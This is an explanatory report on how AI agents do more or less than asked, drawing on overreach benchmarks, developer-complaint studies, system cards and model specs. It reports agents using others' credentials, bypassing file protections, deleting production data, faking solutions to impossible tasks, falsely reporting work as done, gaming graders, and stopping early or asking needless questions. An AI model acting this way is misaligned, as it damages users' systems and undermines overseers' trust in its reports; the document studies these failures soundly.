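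The medical model trained on rubrics that mostly reward including content went further in the same direction, writing nearly three times as much and making more false claims. In principle, an absurd caption can maximize either one-sided reward. A caption that names one object clearly in the image gets a perfect CHAIR score, and a caption that lists all 80 kinds of object in COCO gets perfect recall. The CHAIR-trained model moved a long way toward the one-object caption, but none of the captioners rewarded for coverage came close to listing everything. CapRL's reward may offer some protection, because a false detail about something in the questions can lead to a wrong answer and lower the reward. False details about anything else do not affect the reward.

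## How often do agents do more than they were asked, and how often less?

Both errors are common in tests of coding agents. The share of runs in which agents did more than they were asked ranged from almost none to 57%, depending on the product, the model and the definition of overreach. Agents also often left a quarter or more of their tasks unfinished. In real coding sessions, developers objected most often to agents not following instructions, which can involve either error. Agents sometimes report unfinished work as finished, which makes the omission harder to notice.

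An unrequested action can change files, accounts or live systems, so it can do more harm than an unrequested paragraph, which takes up some of the reader's time. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS, which runs a system that car-rental businesses rely on. An agent was reportedly working on a task in a test environment when it deleted the company's production database and backups. If it had stopped halfway through the task instead, someone could have told it to continue. Most unfinished tasks leave the user roughly where they started, though some omissions are also hard to undo, such as skipping a backup before replacing a database.

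### Why completion tests miss overreach

Most coding benchmarks check whether the finished program passes a set of tests. Like a rubric made up entirely of presence criteria, these tests check only for the requested result, so an agent that fixes a bug and also deletes an unrelated file gets the same score as one that only fixes the bug.

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of moving an old database to a new format, in a working folder that contained a file with live production credentials. All four agents wrote the migration script, but they also copied the production database's connection details into it. A test that checked only for the script would have passed all four.

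For each run, SNARE gives one verdict on whether the agent completed the task and another on whether it overreached. The overreach verdict relies on traps that the researchers define in advance, such as production credentials appearing in the script. Like an absence criterion, a trap misses unwanted actions that nobody anticipated.

### What happens when the prompt states the limits?

OverEager-Bench, the benchmark with the deleted backup file described earlier, has 500 scenarios. Each combines a harmless request with a folder of files and a set of traps. Qu and colleagues kept a scenario only if an agent could complete it without setting off any trap and a scripted reckless agent set off more traps than a scripted cautious one. They ran about 7,500 tests on four agent products with six models. The table covers the three models they tested in all four products.

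| Product | Tasks completed | Overreach with Sonnet 4.6 | Overreach with MiniMax-M2.7 | Overreach with GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.9% | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 71.6% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 73.5% | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 74.8% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Between 25% and 30% of runs didn't complete the task, so unfinished work was more common than overreach in every product. Completion rates differed by only five percentage points between products, while overreach with the same model, Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%, so completion rates are a poor guide to overreach. Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands' low overreach rates to its asking before it continues. OpenHands' figures exclude runs that timed out, which may inflate its completion rate.

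A person who rechecked 50 runs found no overreach that the traps had missed. But about a quarter of the runs the traps flagged were false alarms, all from one type of scenario.

In a separate experiment, Qu and colleagues ran 76 scenarios in Claude Code with and without a block of text stating what the user had authorized. Nothing else in the prompts or folders differed.

| Model | Overreach with the statement | Overreach without it |
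|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

A benchmark that spells out the limits therefore can't show whether an agent would have inferred them. The same result suggests that users benefit from stating the limits, though how much is uncertain. When Qu and colleagues also varied four other features of the scenarios, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points. Results in the small experiment also changed with the random seed. Without the statement, the rate for MiniMax-M2.7 was 21.1% with one seed and 6.6% with another.

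### Why SNARE ranks the products differently

SNARE ran 10,000 tests on the same four products with five models and found overreach in 19.51%. The rate ranged from 4.8% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2% for OpenHands with GLM-5. OpenHands had overreached least in OverEager-Bench but overreached most here, even with the same model:

| Product, with Sonnet 4.6 | OverEager-Bench | SNARE |
|---|---|---|
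| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

One likely reason is that SNARE counts more things as overreach. It flags a run if a trap goes off or if the agent adds or deletes any file without being told to. This catches some harmful changes that nobody anticipated, but it also counts changes the user would have accepted. An agent that writes a short note about its work could count as overreaching. The two benchmarks also used different configurations of the products' secondary models, and nobody has measured how much each difference contributed.

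SNARE also looks for situations in which an agent is likely to overreach. It covers 120 combinations of 24 types of overreach and five ways for the user to express permission, from explicitly allowing an action to explicitly forbidding it. For each combination, it estimates the overreach rate with a Beta(α, β) distribution, whose mean is α / (α + β). Both α and β start at 1. Each run with overreach adds 1 to α, and each run without it adds 1 to β. If the agent overreaches in four of the first ten runs, the distribution is Beta(5, 7), with a mean of 42%.

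In each round, the sampler draws a random value from every distribution and favors the combinations with the highest draws, a method called Thompson sampling. It first gives every type of overreach at least 15 of an agent's 500 runs. It also adds one or two small nudges toward overreach to each scenario's prompt or files.

The 19.51% is therefore the rate at which SNARE could provoke overreach, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge, not an estimate for ordinary use. The sampling may have inflated it only a little, since overreach didn't become more common in later rounds. The nudges and the broad definition could have inflated it more.

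Overreach also depended heavily on the scenario. Of the 953 scenarios run with at least three combinations of product and model, 291 never led to overreach, while 26 led to it in at least 80% of the combinations tried.

### Tests that begin with real work

Invented scenarios can look artificial, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tried to avoid this by starting from 100 real coding sessions, each cut at a natural break. Another model then played the user and made up the results of the agent's commands for up to three more exchanges, and a judge scored only what the agent did after the cut.

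A judge compared each transcript with a different real session and chose the more realistic of the two. It chose the continued sessions 42% of the time, their unaltered originals 43% of the time, and scenarios invented from scratch 29% of the time.

Lim and Neo steered each session toward three situations and tested Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra in each, for 900 audits in total.

| Situation | What counted as overreach | Rate across the three models |
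|---|---|---|
| The user only asks questions | Editing, creating or deleting a file | 6–31% |
| The agent's login fails and a colleague's is within reach | Using the colleague's login | 1–6% |
| The file to be edited is write-protected | Getting around the protection | 87–94% |

Average severity was low, between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10, and about seven in ten audits received the lowest score. The average stayed below 2 even for the write-protected file. Agents can therefore overreach often while doing little harm, at least as this judge measured it.

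Also, getting around the file's protection may not always have been overreach, since an agent might reasonably take the protection for a fault to fix. Lim and Neo therefore repeated this situation with a project rule against editing protected files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer got around the protection at all, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 audits. As in OverEager-Bench, saying what the agent must not do reduced overreach but didn't always prevent it.

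The rates for the other two situations are less certain. In some audits the agent never came across the colleague's login, so 1–6% probably understates how often agents would use one they had found. In the question-only sessions, a human reviewer disagreed with the judge in three of ten audits because the agent had edited only comments or documentation. Those edits met the judge's definition but couldn't have changed how the program ran.

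### Are agents more careful when a mistake could do more damage?

Ji and colleagues tested whether the possible damage affects an agent's decision to act. Their 69 tasks come from DevOps, the work of releasing and running software, and include deleting old code branches and restarting services. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each task, combining four levels of clarity about the action, four about its target and two levels of possible damage. The low-damage versions placed the task in a contained setting, while the high-damage versions placed it on a shared or production system, where a mistake would affect other people and be hard to undo.

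Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the possible damage was low and 64.0% when it was high. Outright refusals rose from 0.5% to 1.0%. However, the two conditions differed only in the wording of the prompt, and the systems were simulated, so agents might be more cautious if they could see real customers' data. The researchers had also turned off the step in which a person approves each action.

How clearly the prompt identified the target mattered far more. When agents acted on a prompt that named the exact target, they did only the right thing 67.9% of the time. When they acted on the vaguest references, such as "the old one" when several items fitted, the rate was 8.6%. Agents usually picked a plausible item without asking which one the user meant.

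| Product and model | Correct action only | Overstepped | No recorded action | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 16.9% | 1.7% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 42.5% | 10.5% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 51.6% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 52.3% | 38.3% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 51.9% | 31.8% |

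In Ji and colleagues' study, agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The paper emphasizes a higher range, 55.8% to 67.8%, which covers only runs in which the agent acted. Both ranges count acting on the wrong target, which is often a substitution, as well as doing more than necessary to the right one.

The fourth column is 100% minus the two columns before it, and it includes runs in which the agent asked a question. Ji and colleagues also report "under-completion" rates of 38.3% to 69.2%, which they define as the share of runs with neither the intended action nor any overstepping. By that definition, each agent's three rates should total 100%, but they total 115% to 121%. The under-completion figures may instead include every run that lacked the intended action, even if the agent did something else.

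Doing nothing is sometimes justified. If three branches match "the old one", the agent should ask which to delete. But the five agents also took no recorded action in 17% to 48% of runs where the prompt named the exact target. Some of those prompts were vague about the action, so these figures are an upper limit on unjustified inaction.

The product a model ran in influenced whether it asked a question or stopped without asking. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often ended with a plan or an analysis. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask the user, but they didn't test this.

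Overstepping was also more common where a small change can affect a whole system. Agents exceeded the necessary scope in 59.8% of runs on deployment and network traffic tasks and in 77.2% of runs on infrastructure and monitoring tasks. In the other areas, the rate was between 14.4% and 37.6%.

### What do developers correct most?

Benchmarks show what agents can do wrong in chosen situations. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* covers real work, analyzing 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. A language model flagged episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and a second pass removed claims that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118 episodes. The last column below sorts the paper's categories based on their definitions, so it is approximate.

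| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | Omission or addition |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Mostly substitution |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | False report, often hiding an omission |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Neither |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% | Neither |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | Addition |
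| Ran a command incorrectly | 2.9% | Neither |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some episodes belong to several categories. Developers most often corrected agents for breaking instructions, but this category includes both omissions, such as skipping a required step, and additions, such as using a forbidden command. No category contains only omissions, so the table can't show which error developers corrected more.

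Agents typically went beyond the request by broadening a narrow task or by treating a question as permission to change something. In one session, a developer asked why a slide was in landscape, and the agent changed the format. The developer had wanted the whole presentation in landscape, so someone had to undo the change.

The table counts only errors that developers complained about. The second pass rejected 13,778 suspected episodes, about 2,060 of them because the developer hadn't objected to the agent's unrequested actions. That is more than the roughly 1,640 episodes of overreach that remained. Developers may have welcomed some of those actions, overlooked others, or undone them without comment.

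The filter removed even more suspected omissions. It rejected about 4,900 because the agent might have done the work outside the recorded chat, and about 1,790 more because the session ended before the agent could finish. Many of these were probably not errors, but the number of rejections shows how hard it is to identify unfinished work from a conversation alone.

Most of the errors did little lasting damage. In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust, and in 8.4% the damage was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of those, the agent did something it wasn't authorized to do, such as finalizing a release without confirmation or deleting unsaved work. This fits the view that more of the risk of irreversible damage comes from overreach, although 11 cases are few and the model's severity labels matched those of experts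 only 64% of the time.

The low rate of damage also depended on developers paying attention. Of the problems that the conversation showed being fixed, the agent fixed 91.5% only after the developer objected and 3.0% on its own. People who leave agents unattended for longer may catch fewer problems. Command-line agents, which tend to get larger tasks than agents built into code editors, also did a larger share of their damage outside the code they were working on.

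### Unfinished work reported as finished

A false report of completion hides an omission that the user would otherwise see. In one of the recorded sessions, a developer asked an agent to confirm that every part of a task was complete and working. The agent reported that all ten parts were in place, but the developer's next message described an error caused by a missing database column.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, false reports of this kind and violations of instructions both grew as a share of developers' complaints, while the share involving plain overreach fell. Complaints of all kinds became less frequent over the same period, so the larger share of false reports doesn't mean that agents misreported their work more often.

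Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has conflicting results on false reports of completion. In conversations that users had rated or that safety filters had flagged, Opus 4.6 misrepresented its work more often than Opus 4.5. When Anthropic had both models redo conversations in which older models had misrepresented their work, Opus 4.6 did so less often than Opus 4.5. Both samples are unusual by design, so neither shows how often this happens in ordinary use.

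Anthropic also gave its models coding tasks that it had made impossible. A model could say the task was impossible or use a trick that appeared to satisfy it. Opus 4.6 used a trick in 50% of cases and Opus 4.5 in 55%. When the prompt told the models to report an impossible task instead of faking a solution, the rates fell to 23% for Opus 4.6 and 35% for Opus 4.5.

Three months later, people who tried Claude Opus 4.8 before its release complained about both errors. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, they reported that it stopped too early, asked unnecessary questions and sometimes told users to go to bed, but also that it deleted files when the need to do so was debatable. Anthropic doesn't say how many people reported each problem, and it notes that some of the feedback didn't match its measurements.

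In those measurements, Opus 4.8 took fewer reckless actions than Opus 4.7 and was much less likely than any earlier Claude model to leave flaws in its code unreported. The complaints about early stopping might mean that Anthropic reduced one error and increased the other as a result, but this can't be confirmed without counts for both models.

### What AI companies report about overreach

Anthropic's employees saw overreach while using Opus 4.6 for their own work. In one case, the model couldn't log in to a service, so it used a credential that it had identified as someone else's. In another, it shut down all of a user's running processes when only one seemed broken. It also destroyed changes that a user had made to some code.

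Anthropic then tested models on computer tasks that it had made impossible to complete as intended. Opus 4.6 often found an unapproved way around the obstacle, more often than earlier models did. For example, when it was supposed to forward an email that didn't exist, it sometimes wrote one from invented information and sent it. Unlike earlier models, it kept overreaching even when its instructions discouraged this. In more than a hundred coding scenarios, however, it was more cautious than Opus 4.5 about destructive actions.

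In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressions while taking them. If that is right, the actions can't be explained only by a failure to recognize the limits.

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its monitoring had found concerning actions in fewer than 0.01% of Claude Mythos 5.1's monitored completions, and that these actions were meant to finish the user's task. The share of tasks affected could be higher, because an agent may produce many completions during one task. If each completion independently had exactly a 0.01% chance of including such an action, about 2% of tasks with 200 completions would include at least one. The reported rate also excludes any actions the monitoring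 missed.

According to Lim and Neo, OpenAI and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, have described similar behavior. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes went beyond what the user had authorized in order to keep a task running. In one case, the user had asked it only to keep a job alive, but when the job stalled, the model copied access credentials to another machine to restart it. Moonshot described Kimi K3 as excessively proactive when it meets small problems or unclear instructions, which is consistent with the model's results in the continuation audits.

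### Is training to blame?

Moonshot speculates that Kimi K3's excessive initiative comes from training on long tasks. Ji and colleagues assert that rewards for completing tasks favor acting over asking. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* suggests that training may reward working code and apparent completion because it is harder to measure whether an agent respects a developer's instructions and reports honestly. All three explanations are conjecture, because none of these sources compares agents trained with different rewards.

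The proposed mechanism is a reward that counts only completed tasks. Suppose an agent that stays within its permissions completes 70% of its tasks, while one that uses other people's credentials when its own fail completes 75%. The reward would favor the second agent, even if nobody intended that. It could also encourage false reports if it depended on the agent's own account of its work or on tests the agent could pass with a trick.

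Anthropic found that in about 0.1% of Opus 4.8's training episodes, the model reasoned about how to satisfy its grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Anthropic worries that this may mean the model prioritizes appearing to succeed over succeeding, but it found no corresponding increase in unwanted behavior.

Training can't be the only cause of overreach. Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 1.1% of OverEager-Bench runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. In SNARE, the product accounted for 56% of the explained variation in overreach and the model for 21%; the rest depended on the combination of the two. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model can therefore change how often the agent overreaches without retraining the model, for instance by making the agent ask before it continues.

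## When is an unrequested addition what the person wanted?

An unrequested addition is most likely to be welcome if many people would want it, few would think to ask for it, and it is easy to undo. OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to consider more than the literal wording of a request, but OpenAI also warns against models deciding for users what they really want. In recent tests, agents often guessed at details only the user knew, and users differed in how closely they wanted to supervise the agents. Offering an addition instead of making it avoids many unwelcome ones, but it takes some of the user's attention.

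### What people leave unsaid

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that conversation works because people expect one another to cooperate. Under what he called the maxim of quantity, they expect a speaker to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. For an AI system's answer, the maxim rules out both omissions and additions.

The maxim also applies to the person making the request, and listeners use it to infer what that person left unsaid. Someone who asks a colleague to book a table for dinner doesn't add that the restaurant should be open, because the colleague already knows that. They should say if the table is for twelve, because the colleague couldn't guess. So when a request doesn't mention a requirement, the requirement may be too obvious to state, or it may not exist.

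Which is more likely depends on how many people want the thing and how many of them say so. Suppose a share p of users want some feature, a share m of those users mention it, and nobody else does. The chance that a user who doesn't mention the feature wants it anyway is

p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + 1 − p)

If half of users want a feature and 90% of those who want it ask for it, only 9% of the users who don't ask want it. If just 10% of those who want it ask, 47% of the users who don't ask want it. An expert's silence is therefore stronger evidence that the feature is unwanted than a beginner's, because an expert would have known to ask.

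*InteractWeb-Bench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests website-building agents on simulated clients who break Grice's maxims. One client breaks the maxim of quantity by asking only for the site's core function, while a hidden specification also covers details such as colors and layout. The agent has to ask about these details or choose sensible defaults. The benchmark counts anything outside the specification as unrequested, but records it separately from the main completion score.

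### One request, four kinds of unstated content

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent, "Add a button that downloads the customer table as a spreadsheet," and nothing else.

| Unstated content | Example | If the agent leaves it out | If the agent does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary step | Write the code that turns the table into a file | The button doesn't work | The developer takes it for granted |
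| Expected feature | Keep "Lee, Ann" in one column despite the comma | The developer finds a bug | The developer may never notice |
| Optional extra | Add a second button for PDF files | Few developers miss it | Some are pleased and others delete it |
| Unwelcome action | Put the new version on the live website | Nothing is lost | Customers may see untested code |

The request implies the conversion code and the correct handling of commas, so leaving out either is an omission. The PDF button and the release are additions.

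The same addition can be classified differently depending on context. Automated tests for the new button are an expected feature in a project where everything else has tests, but an optional extra in a weekend prototype. Releasing the new version could be a necessary step if the developer's standing instructions are to publish every finished change. Popularity alone doesn't make an extra part of the request, because even if 80% of developers would like a PDF button, the other 20% still have to remove it.

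### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that follows instructions only literally is of little help in cases users didn't foresee, where they need it most. OpenAI also warns that a model replaces the user's judgment with its own when it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Its example is an angry email that the user may later regret sending. The model can raise that possibility, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. By that standard,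 adding a warning is helpful, but softening the email without telling the user would presumably be overreach.

If a request is ambiguous, OpenAI wants the model to cover every likely meaning where it can, and to ask for clarification as needed. Covering every meaning works for a factual question, since the user can skip the answer they didn't need, but not when an agent has to delete one of three old code branches.

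For agents, the most relevant rule is that models should control their side effects and tell the user about them. OpenAI has moved this rule from the root level, which users can't override, to the user level, where they can override it explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. The default still favors restraint, because the rule applies when a user says nothing about side effects.

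Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection of the Model Spec on how earlier conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT about a pregnancy in one conversation and, in another, asks it to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. The message shouldn't mention the pregnancy. Mentioning it would be accurate and might explain the change, but most people would object, so an addition can be accurate and relevant and still be unwelcome.

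This is an easy case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully follow the revised spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report.

In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith write that helpfulness should reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions" and is not "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". They generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, except where mistakes would be so severe that predictable behavior matters more.

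In one of their examples, a model learns to add an unrequested recommendation to seek professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't serve the person. This might teach it more generally to protect itself instead of helping. The medical rubrics discussed earlier could encourage the same habit, since they gave points for safety disclaimers.

Both companies reject literalism, but they set different limits on additions. OpenAI lets a model raise a point the user has overlooked but leaves the choice to the user. Anthropic leaves more to Claude's judgment of what would serve the person, though Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. They acknowledge that relying on judgment makes behavior harder to predict and evaluate. This makes additions harder to grade, because a grader can check an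 agent's work more easily against a rule such as "don't release without permission" than against a general standard of good judgment.

### The case for initiative and the case for restraint

Initiative can help because people leave a lot out of their requests, as the first section described. A beginner who asks for the download button may not know that a comma in a name can split the name across two columns. An agent that does only what was literally requested would then deliver a broken file, and the beginner wouldn't know what to ask for next. The user would have to think of every requirement, which may be the work they hoped to hand over.

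The case for restraint is that extras create work for the user. Even a well-made PDF button adds code that the developer has to read, test and maintain. If they don't want the button, they have to find its code among the requested changes before they can remove it. A missing extra is usually easier to fix, because the developer can ask for a PDF button in one sentence.

The argument for initiative is strongest for expected features, which users need but may not know how to specify, and the argument for restraint is strongest for optional extras. The two conflict mainly over items such as automated tests, which some developers expect and others consider clutter. To decide whether to add these, an agent needs to know something about the particular user.

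### How much do users differ?

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, had 20 people each complete 20 web tasks with an agent they could interrupt at any time. Half of the tasks were the same for everyone, and the participants chose the rest. Guo and colleagues grouped the participants by how often they stepped in, how much they did themselves, how late they did it, and whether they handed control back:

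- Hands-off users rarely interrupted.
- Hands-on users interrupted often and did much of the work.
- Collaborative users made short, early corrections and let the agent continue.
- Takeover users stepped in rarely and late, then usually finished the task themselves.

The researchers set the number of groups at four in advance, and 20 people are too few to show how common each style is. But the differences held across tasks, so they probably reflect the users as well as the work.

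Some participants didn't know what to specify until they saw the agent act. When they asked it to buy toothpaste, for example, they didn't name a brand until it started choosing one they didn't want. Their earlier silence didn't mean that any brand would do. This complicates the case for asking first, because a user may answer better when looking at a particular tube than when asked about brands in general.

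Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict when a user would step in. In a live study, users rated agents that used these predictions 36.8% more useful than agents without them. The result supports adapting to the user, though the gain could have come from fewer unwanted actions, fewer unnecessary interruptions, or both.

*PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users to vary preferences more systematically, across 31 settings such as wanting to confirm each step or preferring a fast pace. The users revealed their preferences only through how they wrote, and LLM judges rated the interaction from 1 to 5 on seven measures.

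| Model | Average without adaptation | Average with adaptation | Timing of initiative, without | Timing of initiative, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.75 | 4.19 | 3.75 | 4.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.57 | 3.70 | 3.65 | 3.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.18 | 3.55 | 3.30 | 3.75 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.67 | 3.80 | 3.74 | 3.92 |

Adapting to the user's preferences raised the average rating by 7.6%. Efficiency, which covers unnecessary steps and delays, was the lowest-rated measure for every model, with or without adaptation. The judges' ratings correlated with people's at 0.52 to 0.78, so they are a reasonable guide to how people would rate the same conversations. But the researchers chose the preferences themselves, so the study doesn't measure how many real users want fewer confirmations.

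### Do agents ask when they should?

An agent can leave out an optional extra without asking anyone, but it can't complete some requests without details the user didn't give. If a user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent needs a time and a number of guests, so it has to ask or guess.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) contains 130 requests with missing details for agents that operate a simulated iPhone. The agent receives a history of 3,051 events from the user's phone and can ask a simulated user questions. Each missing detail either can be inferred from the history, such as the usual restaurant, or is known only to the user, such as the number of guests.

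Recall and precision measure the two errors in the agent's questions. Recall is the share of details only the user can supply that the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that obtain a new one of these details. Suppose there are two such details, one of which is the number of guests. If the agent asks only which restaurant and what time, and just one of those questions obtains such a detail, both scores are 50%.

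| Agent | Required actions completed | Tasks fully correct | Recall of questions | Precision of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 47.7% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 36.2% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 36.2% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next | 77.6% | 31.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 30.0% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
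| Qwen 3.8-27B | 77.5% | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

Every agent failed to ask about more than half of the details that only the user knew, and between 23% and 40% of the agents' questions were unnecessary. Claude Opus 5 carried out nearly all the required actions but got fewer than half of the tasks fully right. A test that checked only whether the agent had made a reservation would miss most of this, because a booking for the wrong number of people would pass.

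Agents sometimes guessed correctly. Kimi K3 asked about 16% of the details that only the user knew but satisfied 39% of the criteria that depended on them, even though Ning and colleagues had tried to choose values that differed from the apps' defaults. An agent that guesses can therefore be right often enough to seem competent.

Adding a separate clarification step made agents ask more questions and raised both recall and the number of successful tasks, but a smaller share of the questions were necessary. The benchmark may exaggerate the harm of not asking, because its simulated user never volunteers information. It also covers only one fictional person, so it can't measure how much different users mind being asked.

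### Offering an extra, and what a question costs

An agent can also finish the requested work and then offer the extra. The developer who asked for a download button would get the button and a sentence such as "I can add a PDF version too." Unlike a question asked beforehand, this doesn't delay the work.

A simple calculation shows when an offer is the best choice. Let p be the chance that the user wants the extra, b its benefit if they do, c the cost of finding and undoing it if they don't, and q the cost of reading and answering the offer. The expected values are:

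- leave it out: 0
- do it: pb − (1 − p)c
- offer it: pb − q

Offering is best when q/b < p < 1 − q/c. Suppose the PDF button would save ten minutes (b), removing it would take five (c), and answering the offer takes one (q). The agent should then offer the button if the chance that the developer wants it (p) is between 10% and 80%, build it without asking if the chance is higher, and leave it out if the chance is lower. If undoing an action would take ten hours, as it might after a faulty release to the live site, and the other figures stay the same, the upper limit rises to 99.8%. An agent should therefore almost never take such an action without asking, even if the user would very likely approve.

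The calculation assumes that the user reads each offer and thinks before answering. A developer who has to approve twenty small steps may stop reading them, and then asking for confirmation takes time without preventing mistakes. Ten suggestions at the end of every task would also be unrequested additions, and the user would have to read through them to find the one that matters. An agent can take less of the user's time by combining related questions into one message and remembering the answers. But a remembered answer can go out of date. Some tasks in *iPrefBench* cover this, for example when a user who has usually booked window seats has switched to aisle seats in recent months.

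## How should training weight the two errors?

No fixed ratio suits every task. If judges often miss one of the errors, improving detection is usually safer than raising the penalty, because a larger penalty also applies to responses flagged by mistake. Separate rewards for including what was requested and leaving out what was not have worked in image training, provided the second reward applied only to prompts that left little room for invention. For agents, the penalty should depend largely on whether the user can undo the mistake.

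### How missed errors distort a learned reward

Suppose a rater compares a flawless output with one that has a single error, and the error's true cost is c points on the Bradley-Terry scale. The rater notices the error with probability d. A rater who notices it chooses the flawless output with probability σ(c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c)), and one who doesn't notice picks at random. The flawless output therefore wins with probability

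P = d·σ(c) + (1 − d) / 2

A reward model that fits these choices learns a gap between the two outputs equal to the log-odds of P:

learned gap = ln(P / (1 − P))

The table shows the learned gap for an error that raters notice 90% of the time and for one they notice 30% of the time.

| True cost c | Learned gap, 90% noticed | Learned gap, 30% noticed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 3.0 |
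| 2 | 1.68 | 0.47 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 2.65 | 0.60 | 4.4 |

If raters deduct 2 points for each addition or omission they notice, but notice 90% of additions and 30% of omissions, the reward model learns to penalize additions about three times as heavily.

This illustration uses hypothetical detection rates and assumes that each comparison involves only one error, that raters never imagine errors, and that noticing an error doesn't depend on its severity. It also assumes that raters who miss an error have no preference between the answers, which may be too optimistic. If raters notice an invented detail only 10% of the time, and those who miss it prefer the fuller answer 60% of the time, the learned gap for a 2-point error is −0.21, so the reward model favors the answer with the invented detail. When raters notice both kinds of error equally often, as the physicians and radiologists roughly did,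 equally severe errors receive equal penalties.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that errors in a reward can harm training, hardly affect it, or help it. A ratio of 3.6 to 1 in the reward therefore doesn't mean the trained model will make 3.6 times as many omissions as additions.

### Why better detection is safer than a larger penalty

A developer who suspects this distortion could multiply the penalty for omissions alone by 3.6, since multiplying both penalties by the same number wouldn't change their ratio. This correction requires a separate count of omissions, which a single learned score doesn't provide. The right multiplier also depends on severity, as the table shows. When raters detect 30% of omissions, the learned gap can't exceed ln(1.3 / 0.7), or 0.62, so the reward model barely distinguishes a serious omission from a catastrophic one.

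Another option is to model what raters missed. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies raters who see only part of what happened. In its examples, reward learning that modeled what the raters could see did better than the usual kind, which assumes that they saw everything. In the illustration above, this would mean solving the formula for c:

σ(c) = (P − (1 − d) / 2) / d

With the right value of d, this recovers the true cost of 2, but the correction is least reliable when raters miss the most omissions. If raters notice 30% of omissions, a developer who believes the rate is 25% gets an estimate of 3.1, and one who believes it is 35% gets 1.6. If raters notice 90%, being wrong by the same five percentage points gives estimates of 2.2 and 1.8.

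Larger penalties also lower the scores of good outputs that are wrongly flagged. One of the clinical judges described earlier flagged 40% of the notes with omissions and 32% of the clean ones. To make notes with omissions score one point lower than clean notes on average, each flag would have to deduct about 12 points, and clean notes would lose an average of almost 4. The pipeline that listed the facts and checked each one flagged only 25% of the notes with omissions but 3% of the clean ones, so each flag would have to deduct less than 5 points, and clean notes would lose an average of about 0.1.

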